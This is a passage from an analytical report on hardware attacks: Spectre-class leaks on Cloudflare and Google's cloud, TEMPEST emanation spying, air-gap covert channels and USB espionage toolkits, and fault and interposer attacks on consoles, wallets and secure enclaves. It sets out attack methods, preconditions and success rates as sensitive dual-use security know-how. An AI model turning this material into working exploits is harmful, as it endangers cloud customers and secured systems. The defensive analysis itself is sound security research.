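Cloudflare improved the detector so it no longer waits for a program to finish before acting. It also added two barriers that don't depend on recognising an attack. One changes the software that runs customers' programs, removing most of the full memory addresses that the attack had used to reach outside its own area.

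The other barrier, in service since September 2025, uses a processor feature that assigns a numbered key to each region of memory. A program without the right key cannot read the region, even during speculative execution. Only about 12 keys are available for tens of thousands of customers, so many customers must share a key. Cloudflare arranges the keys so that programs near one another in memory never have the same one. If it assigned them at random, the barrier would block about 92 percent of attempts, because an attacker would have the victim's key one time in 12.

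Neither barrier is a complete defense, according to both publications. Other forms of Spectre might still work inside the shared process, but the published attack no longer does. Cloudflare waited until August 2026, almost a year after it introduced the keys, to publish the details.

Cloudflare saw no sign of exploitation in three years, but its detector missed this attack, so that record offers some reassurance about clumsy attackers and very little about skilled ones.

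### Rain: stealing a key on Google's cloud

In its Rain project, VUSec attacked a more common kind of cloud, in which each customer rents a virtual machine that behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor divides the physical machine among these virtual machines. VUSec combined two old weaknesses. An attacker could use a piece of code in the hypervisor to bring another customer's data into the processor's cache, then read it using L1TF, the Intel flaw from 2018.

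The researchers rented whole physical machines so that they could reach only their own data, although the group's project page describes leaking keys "from other customers". Amazon and Google had agreed to the tests and knew in advance which machines the group would attack and when. According to Hertogh and colleagues, both companies confirmed that these machines had the same hardware and software as machines shared by many customers.

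The researchers targeted a web server's 2,048-bit private key, which would let a thief impersonate the website. They ran the attack 28 times on mostly idle Google machines and got the complete key 25 times. The other three runs failed at the first step.

They then tested the attack under heavy noise. Three more virtual machines on the same hardware put heavy loads on the cache, disk and network, while another computer visited the web server 100 times a second. The attack succeeded in all ten runs, so the true success rate could be as low as 74 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, but the result shows that heavy noise does not reliably prevent the attack.

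| Google machine | Runs | Complete key | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly idle | 28 | 25 (89%) | 14.2 hours |
| Heavily loaded | 10 | 10 (100%) | 15.2 hours |

The attack's first step was to locate one piece of the hypervisor's data in the machine's physical memory, which the attacker needed as a starting point. In the idle runs, this step could take anywhere from half an hour to three days, depending on luck, and on average it took three-quarters of the total time. The program then followed a trail of stored addresses to the victim's virtual machine, then to the web server and finally to the key. Reading the key took only about 3 percent of the time.

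A slow attack of this kind suits secrets that stay valid for a long time. Web servers often keep the same private key for weeks or months, so 15 hours is fast enough to steal one, but many login tokens would have expired by then.

Google had an extra defence that it has never described publicly. It made about half of the bytes read wrong, compared with about 5 percent on Amazon's cloud. The reading speed was roughly one byte a second on both. The researchers got around the errors by rereading data and checking that each result made sense.

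Unlike a password or a private document, the key could be checked mathematically for errors. A key of this type comes from two large prime numbers, each about 1,024 bits long, and the attack read both. Only about one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, so a misread number would almost always fail a primality test. A thief can therefore tell whether a stolen key is right without having the correct key to compare it with.

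### The same attack on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) also used vulnerable Intel processors, and the researchers easily rented one. Their attack read hypervisor data and detected other virtual machines, but it read nothing inside them because of the precaution that kept customers' memory out of reach. The attack therefore worked on a live service but did not obtain the secret the researchers had planted, so it falls short of the third level.

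AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that the company also tries to guard against types of flaw that nobody yet knows how to exploit in practice. Rain is good evidence for that policy, because AWS took the precaution before anyone had built the attack.

Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that AWS customers' data "is not at risk" and that customers did not need to do anything. Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) agreed in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* that customers faced no direct risk, but they considered the system's security weakened because information about the hypervisor could help an attacker exploit another flaw. They also did not check every place where a customer's data might still be reachable. The two assessments can both be true, since Saidi was describing this attack and the researchers were also considering future ones.

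### How Google replied

Google accepted that the attack posed a direct threat to its customers. It paid the researchers $151,515, the highest reward its cloud programme had given, according to the WHY2025 page for their talk. A Google spokesperson told the news site CyberScoop that the company had applied new fixes to the affected systems (*Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data in public clouds*).

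One fix was a small correction to the hypervisor code that the researchers wrote, Linux adopted, and both Google and Amazon installed. It closes only the opening that VUSec had used, which the group had found within a few hours of reading the code by hand. On its older processors, Google therefore also introduced a broader defence that keeps sensitive memory inaccessible to the hypervisor most of the time.

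The attack affected Google's N1 machines, all of which reportedly used vulnerable Intel processors, and some of Amazon's C5 machines. Google's new defence should protect the N1 machines, and Amazon's precaution already protected the C5 machines. Smaller cloud companies with processors of the same age could still be exposed if they have installed neither the fix nor a broader defence. VUSec informed other providers before publishing the attack in August 2025, but there is no public record of what each did.

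### Recent attacks without a live test

Other researchers have since reported faster or more widely applicable attacks, though not against a live service. VMScape, from September 2025, lets a virtual machine read the memory of a program running outside it on the same computer. On a recent AMD processor, it read 32 bytes a second, including disk encryption keys (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025). The target program was widely used, unmodified software, so the result belongs at the second level of success.

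Interrupt Injection, from August 2026, works on both Intel and AMD processors. It lets an ordinary user read the operating system's memory with about 92 percent accuracy, according to Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026). The researchers used it to read the protected file that holds the administrator's password data, the same file that the CANVAS exploit copied. All current defences against this type of Spectre attack were switched on, which also places Interrupt Injection at the second level.

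VUSec's Branch Target Reuse, from September 2026, appears to belong at the second level too.

These results weaken, but don't remove, one of the main objections to Rain, that it needed processors from 2018 or earlier. A test on a researcher's own computer doesn't show whether a cloud company's additional precautions would have stopped the attack, as they did on AWS.

### Why the attacker needs a small secret

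All these attacks read memory slowly. The table shows how long each attack would take to read a 256-bit key once and to read one gigabyte, if the attacker could sustain the reported speed.

| Attack | Speed | 256-bit key | One gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, first test | 120 bits an hour | 2.1 hours | 7,600 years |
| Cloudflare, second test | 12 bits a second | 21 seconds | 21 years |
| Rain on Google's cloud | about 1 byte a second | 32 seconds | 32 years |
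| VMScape | 32 bytes a second | 1 second | 1 year |

Copying a customer's database this way is infeasible. Stealing a key is more practical because a few dozen or a few hundred bytes can unlock everything the key protects. The attacker could then use the key to copy the database by ordinary means, at ordinary speeds.

The figures for leaking a key do not include the work of finding it in memory. Google's machine had roughly 825 gigabytes of memory, which would take about 26,000 years to read at one byte a second. Rain needed only 14 hours because it could follow the operating systems' records of where data is stored. The attack on Cloudflare also followed stored addresses to reach the token. This kind of search requires detailed knowledge of the software. Before the attack could run, VUSec had to work out by hand how Google's and Amazon's private versions of the hypervisor differed from the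 public one.

In 2021, Cloudflare estimated that an attacker would have to read hundreds or thousands of other bits to find interesting ones. Reading an extra 1,000 bits would add more than eight hours to the first attack but only 83 seconds to the second, which makes searching practical.

### What both attacks depended on

The attacks on Cloudflare and Google had five preconditions in common, but the researchers did not have to meet them in the same way.

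| Precondition | Cloudflare | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's program on the victim's processor | Same process, easy to arrange | Same machine, which the researchers had rented |
| Code that handles the secret unsafely | Attacker supplied it | Already in the hypervisor |
| A weakness that nobody had repaired | Spectre within a shared process | L1TF, only partly blocked |
| Tolerable noise | Slower on busy servers | No clear effect |
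| A small, valuable secret | Planted login token | Private key of a test web server |

Code that a Spectre attack can exploit is usually hard to find in operating systems and hypervisors, because developers remove it when they recognise it. A service that runs strangers' programs in a shared process lacks this protection, because an attacker can write exploitable code and run it as a customer. Browser makers moved websites into separate processes partly for this reason.

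Reaching the same physical machine is the precondition that the Google experiment tested least. The researchers put attacker and victim side by side by renting the whole machine. A real attacker who wanted one particular company's key would have to land on its machine among all those in the cloud. If the provider placed customers at random on *N* suitable machines, then an attacker who rented *k* virtual machines would have a chance of

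P(at least one beside the victim) = 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*k*

With 10,000 machines and 100 rentals, the attacker's chance of sharing a machine with the target is about 1 percent. A 50 percent chance would take about 6,900 rentals, which would be expensive and might draw attention. Providers don't place customers entirely at random, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

An attacker who accepts any victim doesn't have this problem, because the attack on Google listed whichever virtual machines were present. Old processors are also easy to look for. VUSec's program could usually rule out newer ones from inside a rented machine, and a customer can request an older machine type by name. Whether the provider still rents out vulnerable processors matters more to such an attacker than their share of the cloud.

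Once the attacker shared a vulnerable Google machine with the victim, 35 of 38 attempts (92 percent) succeeded. This is among the few published success rates for a complete theft on a commercial service. It does not apply to the cloud as a whole, because it counts only attempts in which the attacker had already reached the right machine and that machine was vulnerable.

### Beaten defences or timely repairs

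These experiments can be cited both for and against the view that Spectre-class attacks are a practical threat. In support of that view, the defences failed. Cloudflare's detector had caught every attack in the company's own tests but missed one designed by people who understood the detector. Linux's partial defence against L1TF did not stop VUSec. Cloudflare had expected a real attack to take days or weeks, but once the attack was running, it read a key in less than a minute.

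A sceptic can reply that the experiments show testing and repair working, since the companies found the faults before any known criminal did. Cloudflare's own staff led the second test, and Google and Amazon gave VUSec free access to their clouds. All three companies had defences in place before the details became public, and no customer is known to have lost data.

The sceptic is right about the order of publication, but that doesn't show that the repairs came before any malicious attack. Several of the techniques in the second Cloudflare attack had been public since 2021. Researchers had described the combination behind Rain in 2019, and one of them had demonstrated it on a hypervisor that he had deliberately made vulnerable. A capable group therefore had several years to build either attack, and none of the three companies had monitoring that would reliably have detected it.

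Such an attack would still have taken unusual skill. Schwarzl and colleagues had to invent a more stable form of the attack because Cloudflare updates its software so often, and VUSec's program had to recover from constant misreadings over many hours. An intelligence agency with its own specialists is therefore a more plausible attacker than a criminal.

Amazon's customers were safe from Rain throughout the period because the attack could not reach their data. Cloudflare and Google have since taken steps to put their customers' data out of reach too. A provider can therefore reduce a published attack's success rate from nearly 100% to zero with one change, and customers may never learn when it was made.

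## Spying through sound and radio emissions

Governments have spied through sound and radio emissions since at least 1960. This requires only a receiver near the target, whereas the attacks on Cloudflare and Google needed a program running on the victim's processor.

Covert channels across air gaps can also use radio or sound, but in these attacks malicious software on the isolated computer sends the signal on purpose. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a real attacker has crossed an air gap this way. Spies' success at listening to cipher machines is little evidence that anyone uses covert channels, even though both involve picking up a faint signal from a machine.

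### The Cold War record

*TEMPEST*, an internal history written by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 1972 and partly declassified in 2007, traces the subject to 1943 at Bell Labs, whose parent company had sold the US military a machine for enciphering teleprinter messages. During a test, a researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine advanced a step. The researcher could read the original message by studying the spikes.

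The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could use such a faint signal in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up their equipment in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from an Army cipher centre. They recorded for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 percent of the text. Reading real messages was a harder test than reading a planted secret, but the Army had agreed to it. Bell had also supplied the cipher machine, so its engineers knew what to look for. According to the NSA, analysts have rarely matched their speed since.

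Bell then built a shielded version of the machine. The casing trapped heat and made repairs very difficult, so the Signal Corps turned it down. Instead, the Corps told commanders to guard a zone about 100 feet across, which would not have included the engineers on Varick Street.

The armed services forgot the problem until 1951, when the CIA read text from the same kind of cipher machine a quarter of a mile down its signal line. New rules told cipher centres to control 200 feet in every direction or to run at least ten teleprinters at once, so that the signals would hide one another. A centre that could do neither needed a waiver. Officials chose 200 feet because they thought it was the largest zone most stations could manage, and nobody had measured whether it was a safe distance.

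Searches produced evidence that other countries might be listening. In 1962, an American officer in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital carport, about 100 feet from a US cipher centre. It had disappeared by the next day. One television antenna on the hospital's roof pointed at the cipher centre, while all the others pointed towards Tokyo. In 1964, searchers found more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow, along with a large metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area. Searchers also found microphones in Prague, Budapest and Warsaw.

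The NSA history also describes Soviet radio-interference rules from 1954 that set much stricter limits for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters produced much less interference. This suggests that Soviet officials may already have known that a teleprinter's emissions could reveal its messages.

None of these finds proves that anyone recovered a message. The antenna vanished before specialists could examine it, and the microphones may have been there only to record conversations. The British operation against the French embassy, which Anderson describes, is still the case with the clearest evidence of success.

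### Why a screen is easier to overhear than a keystroke

American specialists found that sound was difficult to exploit from outside the room. Even a piece of paper between a keyboard and the microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording. Directional microphones worked at hundreds of feet, but only with a clear line of sight to the machine. Otherwise, a spy needed a microphone in the room, such as a telephone left off the hook. Ordinary soundproofing made the spy's job easier because it removed echoes.

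Radio carries further. The NSA put the range at half a mile or more through the air, and a mile or more along power lines or water pipes. In open air, the power that reaches an antenna falls with the square of the distance *r*:

received power ∝ 1/*r*²

A listener who moves from 10 metres to 100 metres away therefore gets a signal 100 times weaker. If the signal repeats, the listener can make up the loss by averaging. Random noise differs from one repetition to the next while the signal stays the same, so averaging *n* copies multiplies the ratio of signal power to noise power by *n*. A typical screen redraws its picture 60 times a second, so if the picture doesn't change, the listener can collect the 100 copies needed in under two seconds.

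A keystroke happens only once, so an attacker has no repeated signal to average. The calculation is optimistic even for a screen, because walls absorb some of the signal and neighbouring screens emit repeating signals of their own.

### What Congress asked in 2026

On 4 March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, to investigate emanation spying. They asked how large the threat is, whether the government's defences work and what more officials could safely tell the public. They also asked what it would cost to build protection into phones and computers, and whether the law should require it. Wyden's office (2026) published their letter together with the memorandum by Jaikaran and Benson.

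The last such review was GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), which examined whether the Defense Department and the armed services followed national policy. Jaikaran and Benson saw no sign in the unclassified version that the auditors had tested whether the protection worked. GAO does not appear to have published a reply to the 2026 letter or a new report by early December.

Wyden and Congresswoman Shontel Brown write that academic research has put these methods within reach of criminals, "surveillance mercenaries" and private investigators. Brown adds in her office's *Brown, Wyden Urge Federal Watchdog to Investigate an Unmonitored Surveillance Technique* (2026) that the government "has failed to act to protect the American people". Neither document names a victim or an incident.

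Jaikaran and Benson write that intelligence services used emanation attacks in the decades after the 1960s, but they name no operation. They say the equipment is now easy to buy, but that less is known about how much skill an attack takes and whether attacks demonstrated in laboratories work against real targets. They also think ordinary hacking works so well that attackers need emanations only "in the most unique circumstances".

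A foreign intelligence service might spy through sound or radio emissions because listening leaves no malware for the victim to find. The spy still needs a receiver within range, though it could be in a rented flat across the street. Jaikaran and Benson say that listening also saves the spy from placing a sensor nearby, but this is hard to reconcile with their own limit of about a mile for a radio antenna.

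Computers have also changed since the NSA wrote its history. Jaikaran and Benson note that mechanical switches and spinning disks gave off a lot of usable signal, and the move to digital parts changed what a listener can get. In a data centre, each computer is hidden among many others and outsiders are kept at a distance. A phone moves, so a spy can't leave a sensor beside it. But researchers have since recovered keystrokes from keyboards (2009), pictures from flat-screen televisions (2013) and images from display cables (2020).

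The memorandum suggests encryption as one defence, since a listener would then pick up only scrambled data. Encryption protects data on a cable, but not on a screen or keyboard, where people have to read or type unencrypted text.

The memorandum is best supported on policy. Jaikaran and Benson found no public documents setting uniform federal rules on emanations, and the current US standard for cipher equipment no longer mentions TEMPEST, although the 2001 version did. The published evidence on whether anyone is spying this way today is hardly better than it was before the letter.

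### How much a covert channel can carry

*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026) added a covert channel to the two dozen or so already published. It showed that software on an isolated computer can signal by changing how the machine powers its USB devices. The receiver can be a phone that starts and stops charging, a person or camera watching the light on a mouse, or a radio antenna.

Choi and colleagues also collected the speeds of earlier channels. The table lists the fastest reported speed of each and how long it would take to send a 256-bit key or a gigabyte of data at that speed.

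| Channel and signal | Receiver | Fastest speed | 256-bit key | One gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper: processor heat | Heat sensor in a nearby computer | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 114,000 years |
| SPECTER: USB power | Phone or observer | 1 bit a second | 4 minutes | 250 years |
| MAGNETO: processor's magnetic field | Phone | 5 bits a second | 51 seconds | 51 years |
| CASPER: internal speaker | Microphone | 20 bits a second | 13 seconds | 13 years |
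| MOSQUITO: loudspeakers | Speakers or headphones | 166 bits a second | 1.5 seconds | 18 months |
| USBee: radio from USB data lines | Radio receiver | 640 bits a second | 0.4 seconds | 5 months |
| PowerHammer: current in mains wiring | Sensor on the wiring | 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds | 3 months |

Most of these channels could send a password or a key in a few minutes, but none could send a large collection of documents in a reasonable time. By comparison, an ordinary USB stick can copy a gigabyte in a minute or two.

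The published ranges are short too. AirHopper's FM radio signal reached a phone about seven metres away. USBee's signal carried about nine metres, and a channel that used hard disk noise reached two metres. In SPECTER's radio version, the antenna was touching the USB cable.

Speed and range also work against each other. The highest rate at which any channel can carry data without errors is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

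where *B* is the width of the band of frequencies it uses, *S* is the power of the signal at the receiver and *N* is the power of the noise. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, this is close to 1.44 × *B* × *S*/*N*, so the rate is proportional to the signal's power. Doubling the distance in open air cuts that power to a quarter, and the best possible rate falls to a quarter with it. Doubling the noise halves the rate. A speed measured in a quiet laboratory at close range is therefore near the top of what an attacker could expect in a busy office.

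### Getting the software in and the receiver close

Like every covert channel, SPECTER needs malicious software, but it also requires administrator rights on the isolated computer. Choi and colleagues did not study how an attacker would get those rights.

Attackers have got malicious software onto isolated networks. *Mind The Gap* cites Stuxnet, USBFerry, ProjectSauron and Agent.btz, a worm that reached a classified US military network. These cases are evidence for the first step of the researchers' scenario, but not for the step in which the software sends data out by radio, heat or sound. An attacker who got in on a USB drive can often get the data out on one too.

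A receiver then has to be near the computer at the right time. The attacker can send somebody with an antenna, or infect a phone that an employee carries past it. Both are hard at a site that searches visitors and bans phones, and sites with isolated networks are more likely than most to do so.

Users may also notice the signal, because SPECTER can trigger notifications on the computer, make a phone's charging symbol appear and disappear, or interrupt the mouse. Choi and colleagues therefore expect an attacker to wait until nobody is at the desk. Some Android phones responded only after the researchers changed a USB setting from its default. With iPhones, a person had to watch the charging symbol and write down the bits.

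SPECTER would be most useful to an attacker at a site that lets staff charge phones from isolated computers but blocks or monitors file copying, because a USB stick would raise an alarm there and a charging phone might not. It is unclear how many secure sites have such a policy.

Most of this research is about getting data out, but *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, December 2025) demonstrated a way to send data in. The wiring on a circuit board can act as a crude antenna, so a small device with no radio can still receive radio signals. An attacker could use this to send commands to malware already inside an isolated site.

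### What spies have used to cross air gaps

The best evidence about real attacks on isolated networks is a review by the Slovak security company ESET (2021). It compared all 17 toolkits known at the time that attackers had built to cross air gaps, using the published findings of more than ten organisations. The toolkits spanned 15 years and were all for espionage. They all used USB drives to carry data, and ESET found no "actual or suspected use of covert physical transmission".

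ESET counted any toolkit with a hidden offline link between the isolated computer and the attacker, so one that used radio or sound would have qualified. About half of the 17 toolkits could only send data out and could not receive new instructions, so their operators had to decide in advance which files to steal.

The sample is small and not random. Even if the 17 toolkits were a random selection, as many as 16 percent of all such toolkits could use a physical channel, at the 95 percent confidence level. Security companies learn about new malware mostly from reports that their products send over the internet, and isolated computers send none, as ESET acknowledges. A toolkit that relies on USB drives usually also infects an internet-connected computer, where antivirus software may catch it. One that sent its data out by radio would give investigators fewer chances to find it. But it would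 still have to get in, and all 17 got in on a USB drive.

Later cases fit the pattern. In October 2024, ESET described two toolkits belonging to GoldenJackal, a spying group that nobody has firmly linked to a country. The group used the first against the isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and the second against a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024.

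The older toolkit used USB drives to carry programs and data to and from isolated computers. Malware on an internet-connected computer hid a program, probably disguised as a folder, on any USB drive plugged into it. When an employee opened the program on an isolated computer, the malware installed itself there and wrote a description of the machine to the drive. When the drive was next plugged into the connected computer, the malware there sent the description to the attackers, who could send back more programs the same way. ESET inferred that another component copied stolen files onto the drive, but never found that component.

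Moving data by drive is slow because somebody has to carry the drive across the room for every exchange. But the drive can hold gigabytes, and the victim's own staff carry it, so the attackers need no antenna or agent nearby.

In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign in which APT37, a group backed by North Korea, used tools that relay commands and stolen data on removable drives. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, names no isolated network that the group reached. The case is good evidence of what the attackers built the tools to do, but not that they reached an isolated network.

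A confirmed virus infection spread inside a secure Japanese army network for nearly a year from USB drives delivered during earthquake relief in March 2024, according to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Six of the eight drives carried the virus, and infected drives had been connected to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. The army discovered the infection in February 2025, after a soldier reported a slow computer. The virus spread despite rules requiring staff to scan the drives. The infection alone doesn't prove that any data left the network.

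Defenders could make USB drives much harder for attackers to use. ESET (2021) recommends disabling USB ports, cleaning every drive before it reaches an isolated computer, and stopping programs from running directly off a drive. If many sites did this well, attackers would have more reason to try radio or sound, but they would also lose their usual way of getting the malware onto isolated computers.

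### Ultrasound in shops and a disputed case

Some people have claimed that attackers used a physical channel. In 2013, the security researcher Dragos Ruiu reported malware, nicknamed BadBIOS, that seemed to pass messages between isolated laptops using sound too high for people to hear. Other researchers had shown that laptops can do this over nearly 20 metres. But nobody has publicly confirmed that BadBIOS existed, and ESET wrote in 2021 that no alleged case of this kind had come with a published, peer-reviewed analysis.

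Advertisers have made more use of ultrasound than any known spy. A shop or a television advertisement plays a tone that most adults can't hear, and an app on a phone picks it up through the microphone and reports where the owner is or what they are watching. In 2016, the US Federal Trade Commission warned 12 app developers that their apps appeared to contain SilverPush's software for detecting these tones. In 2017, Daniel Arp and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig reported finding the software in 234 Android apps, and ultrasonic beacons in 4 of the 35 shops they visited in two European cities.

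Ultrasonic beacons have been used in real deployments, sometimes aimed at people who did not know about them, which suggests that an ultrasonic signal can get through in a noisy public place. Spying on an isolated computer would be much harder. A beacon only has to send a short identifying code, not stolen data, and its owner can make it as loud as necessary. The phone that picks it up also has its own internet connection.

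### Would a successful operation stay secret?

Emanation spying may be common without the public knowing, because governments would classify every success. The NSA kept its own history of the subject secret for 35 years, and the released version still has sections headed "Seismics" and "Flooding" with the contents blacked out. If a spy agency had picked up emissions from a foreign ministry's screens in 2010 and kept the secret equally long, the public would find out in 2045.

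The victim is also unlikely to expose the operation. Emanation spying changes nothing on the target computer, so investigators would have to find the receiver, and in Japan the receiver disappeared overnight. The lack of recent public cases is therefore very weak evidence that states have stopped spying this way.

Governments' spending on shielded rooms is some evidence that the danger is real, since officials with access to secret reports evidently think the precaution is worthwhile. But the spending does not show how often attacks happen. Officials also set at least one precaution, the 200-foot rule, by what was practical, without knowing how large the danger was.

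Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of covert-channel cases. The malware has to be on the victim's computer, where somebody may eventually find it, and investigators have exposed several USB toolkits after years of use. Leaks have also exposed spy agencies' tools. Three of ESET's 17 toolkits are known only from Vault 7, a collection of leaked CIA documents that describe their use between 2013 and 2016. These three entered the count without being caught, which removes much of the bias towards clumsy attackers, and they too relied on USB drives.

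Another leak, a catalogue of NSA equipment that became public in 2013, shows that the agency did want to cross air gaps by radio. The catalogue included Cottonmouth, a USB plug with a hidden radio transmitter and receiver. An agent had to get the plug into the target computer, but the built-in radio meant that the attack did not depend on faint emissions from a cable or processor. An agency that can plant such hardware has little need for the weaker signals used in most academic demonstrations.

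Classification can't explain the lack of criminal cases, because criminals can't classify their attacks and their victims often go to the police or the press. Wyden and Brown's warning about criminals and private investigators is plausible for a target such as a company's screen facing a public street, but so far it is based on what researchers have shown to be possible.

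## Attacks by people who control the machine

Criminals have made money from fault attacks since the 1990s. In the best-known cases, the attackers had physical possession of the device, often because they had bought or rented it. The victim was the company that had stored something valuable in it, such as the keys to a television channel. Because the companies had not agreed to the attacks, these cases reach the fourth level of success, which no known Rowhammer or Spectre-class attack has reached.

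### Television cards, game consoles and locked wallets

Satellite broadcasters scramble their channels and give each subscriber a smartcard with the keys to unscramble them. In the 1990s, pirates learned to make the card skip a security check by briefly disturbing its electronics. Pirates were already using such faults when Anderson and Markus Kuhn described them in academic papers in 1996 and 1997.

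The American broadcaster DirecTV transmitted signals that disabled pirated cards. Dealers then sold devices called unloopers, which used faults to revive the cards so that viewers could get free channels again. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that helped defendants, DirecTV sent demand letters to more than 170,000 people and sued more than 24,000. Many of those people never carried out a fault attack, because DirecTV pursued buyers of several kinds of smartcard equipment, some of whom had lawful uses for it. Pirates also exploited mistakes in the cards' software. But if even 1 percent of the people sued had used a fault attack, that would be at least 240 people.

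Console owners have used both timing and fault attacks. In 2007, hobbyists used tiny timing differences to make Microsoft's Xbox 360 accept an old version of its system software that had a known flaw. In 2011, a hacker called GliGli published an electrical fault attack on the same console. It let owners run any program, including copied games, and dealers sold chips that performed the attack automatically.

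A later group, Team Xecuter, sold similar chips for the Nintendo Switch. The US Justice Department put the losses to game companies at more than $65 million, and in 2022 a court sentenced one member, Gary Bowser, to 40 months in prison. The loss figure covers everything the group sold, including products that relied on ordinary software flaws.

In the best-documented wallet case, Dan Reich, an American entrepreneur, had forgotten the PIN to a Trezor One, a small device that stores the keys to cryptocurrency. It held about $2 million and would erase itself after 16 wrong guesses. Reich and a friend had already made 12. They hired the hardware engineer Joe Grand, who spent about 12 weeks preparing a fault attack and recovered the money. Trezor had already fixed the flaw in newer versions.

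In 2020, researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken reported that they could extract the keys from two Trezor models in about 15 minutes. A thief with a stolen wallet could do the same, unless its owner had set a passphrase. The well-documented cases, however, are recoveries done for owners. They show that the method works on real wallets holding money, but they aren't recorded thefts.

### What possession changes

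GliGli's attack worked on only about a quarter of attempts, a rate that would put off most people trying to break into somebody else's server. A console can simply restart and try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

P(success within *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 25 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 percent after ten attempts and more than 99 percent after 20. GliGli reported that a console could take a few minutes to start. An owner loses a minute when an attempt crashes the console. The same formula applies to an intruder on a stranger's server, but there each failure may crash the machine or leave an error in a log.

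An attacker who has the machine can also practise beforehand. The volunteers' Rowhammer test often failed because the software had to work out the layout of an unfamiliar machine. Grand bought wallets identical to Reich's, loaded the same software and practised on those, so he made his mistakes on empty ones.

A manufacturer can limit the number of attempts, as Trezor did with its PIN. That works against someone who guesses at the keypad, but Grand read the PIN from the wallet's memory without using up any guesses.

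An owner's largest advantage is being able to choose the machine. An attacker who is allowed to supply the hardware can buy a model with a known weakness, so it no longer matters how few machines are vulnerable.

### A promise to keep the operator out

Cloud customers normally have to trust whoever runs the server, since the operator's software can read everything in a customer's virtual machine. Confidential computing is meant to remove that need. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory and blocks the operator's software from reading it. It also signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the running program to a remote customer. Intel's SGX protects part of one program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

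Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls secure enclaves critical to modern cloud computing. The cloud operator is in the same position as the console owner, controlling a machine that contains a secret the operator is not supposed to be able to read.

### One bad machine and a whole network's key

The Secret Network is a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain together) designed to hide its users' transactions from the people who run those computers. Every computer on the network keeps the same master key inside an SGX enclave. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes a 2022 attack in which researchers bought a machine with a known processor flaw, followed the network's public instructions for joining, and extracted the key. The key could decrypt every private transaction since the current chain began.

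The network's developers estimated that 4 percent of registered nodes might have had vulnerable hardware. An attack on randomly chosen strangers' machines would therefore fail on at least 96 percent of them. This attack needed only one vulnerable node because every node held the same key, and anyone could add another node.

The processor flaw became public on 9 August 2022, and the network stopped accepting new nodes on 4 October. During those eight weeks, anyone with a vulnerable PC could have joined without special skill and kept an encrypted copy of the key. Extracting the key was harder, but they could have done it unseen months or years later, with no further contact with the network. The researchers write that there is no way to know for certain whether anyone else had tried it.

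This attack goes beyond the third level of success because the researchers obtained the real key, not a secret they had planted. It falls short of the fourth because they destroyed the key after using it to sign a message as proof, and they did not report reading anyone's transactions. Strictly speaking, the flaw was not a side channel, because the processor returned leftover data directly and the researchers did not have to infer it from timing.

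The same team's second target was the disc-playing program PowerDVD, which they attacked with Foreshadow, a true Spectre-class attack. Foreshadow exploits L1TF, the Intel flaw that VUSec later used on Google's cloud. The team ran PowerDVD on an outdated computer and stole the key that the processor uses to prove it is genuine. With that key, they could pass off their own software as a protected enclave, and the service that supplies keys for high-definition discs sent them the disc keys.

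CyberLink, which makes PowerDVD, left this opening deliberately. Closing it would have meant turning away customers who hadn't updated their computer's firmware, and few people update firmware just to watch a film. These were again real keys from a working commercial product, although the researchers did not report any resulting piracy.

In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated two attacks that place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. The first, WireTap, extracted SGX's proof-of-identity keys from servers with DDR4 memory, using equipment costing less than $1,000. The second, TEE.fail, extended the method to DDR5 and to TDX. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the team forged an attestation with nonsensical contents that still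 passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

TEE.fail belongs at the second level. The forum post describes demonstrations against a test network and a non-production copy of BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, said that no production system was compromised. Secret Labs, the company behind the Secret Network, said that no data or funds were at risk.

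Both companies had reason to reassure their users. Phala, a company whose blockchain network had used SGX, also reported no evidence of compromise after WireTap, but it took the threat seriously enough to announce that it was moving away from SGX.

### DDRop and SKYFALL

DDRop, which became public in September 2026, exploits the fact that memory encryption lets the processor tell that data in memory is properly encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. An interposer makes the memory discard updates the attacker chooses, so the processor keeps using old data.

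*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parts for one device cost $159, excluding labour and research costs. The attacker must already control the server's operating software and firmware, and must visit the machine once to fit the device, after which the attack runs entirely in software.

On Intel's TDX, the researchers read the memory of a protected virtual machine, in one case by switching on a debugging mode that is supposed to stay off. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of working, so if attempts are independent, at least one of seven would work more than 99 percent of the time. The attacker can then restore the original data, and the victim's attestation looks normal. The researchers also gave their own malicious virtual machine the attestation of a trusted one.

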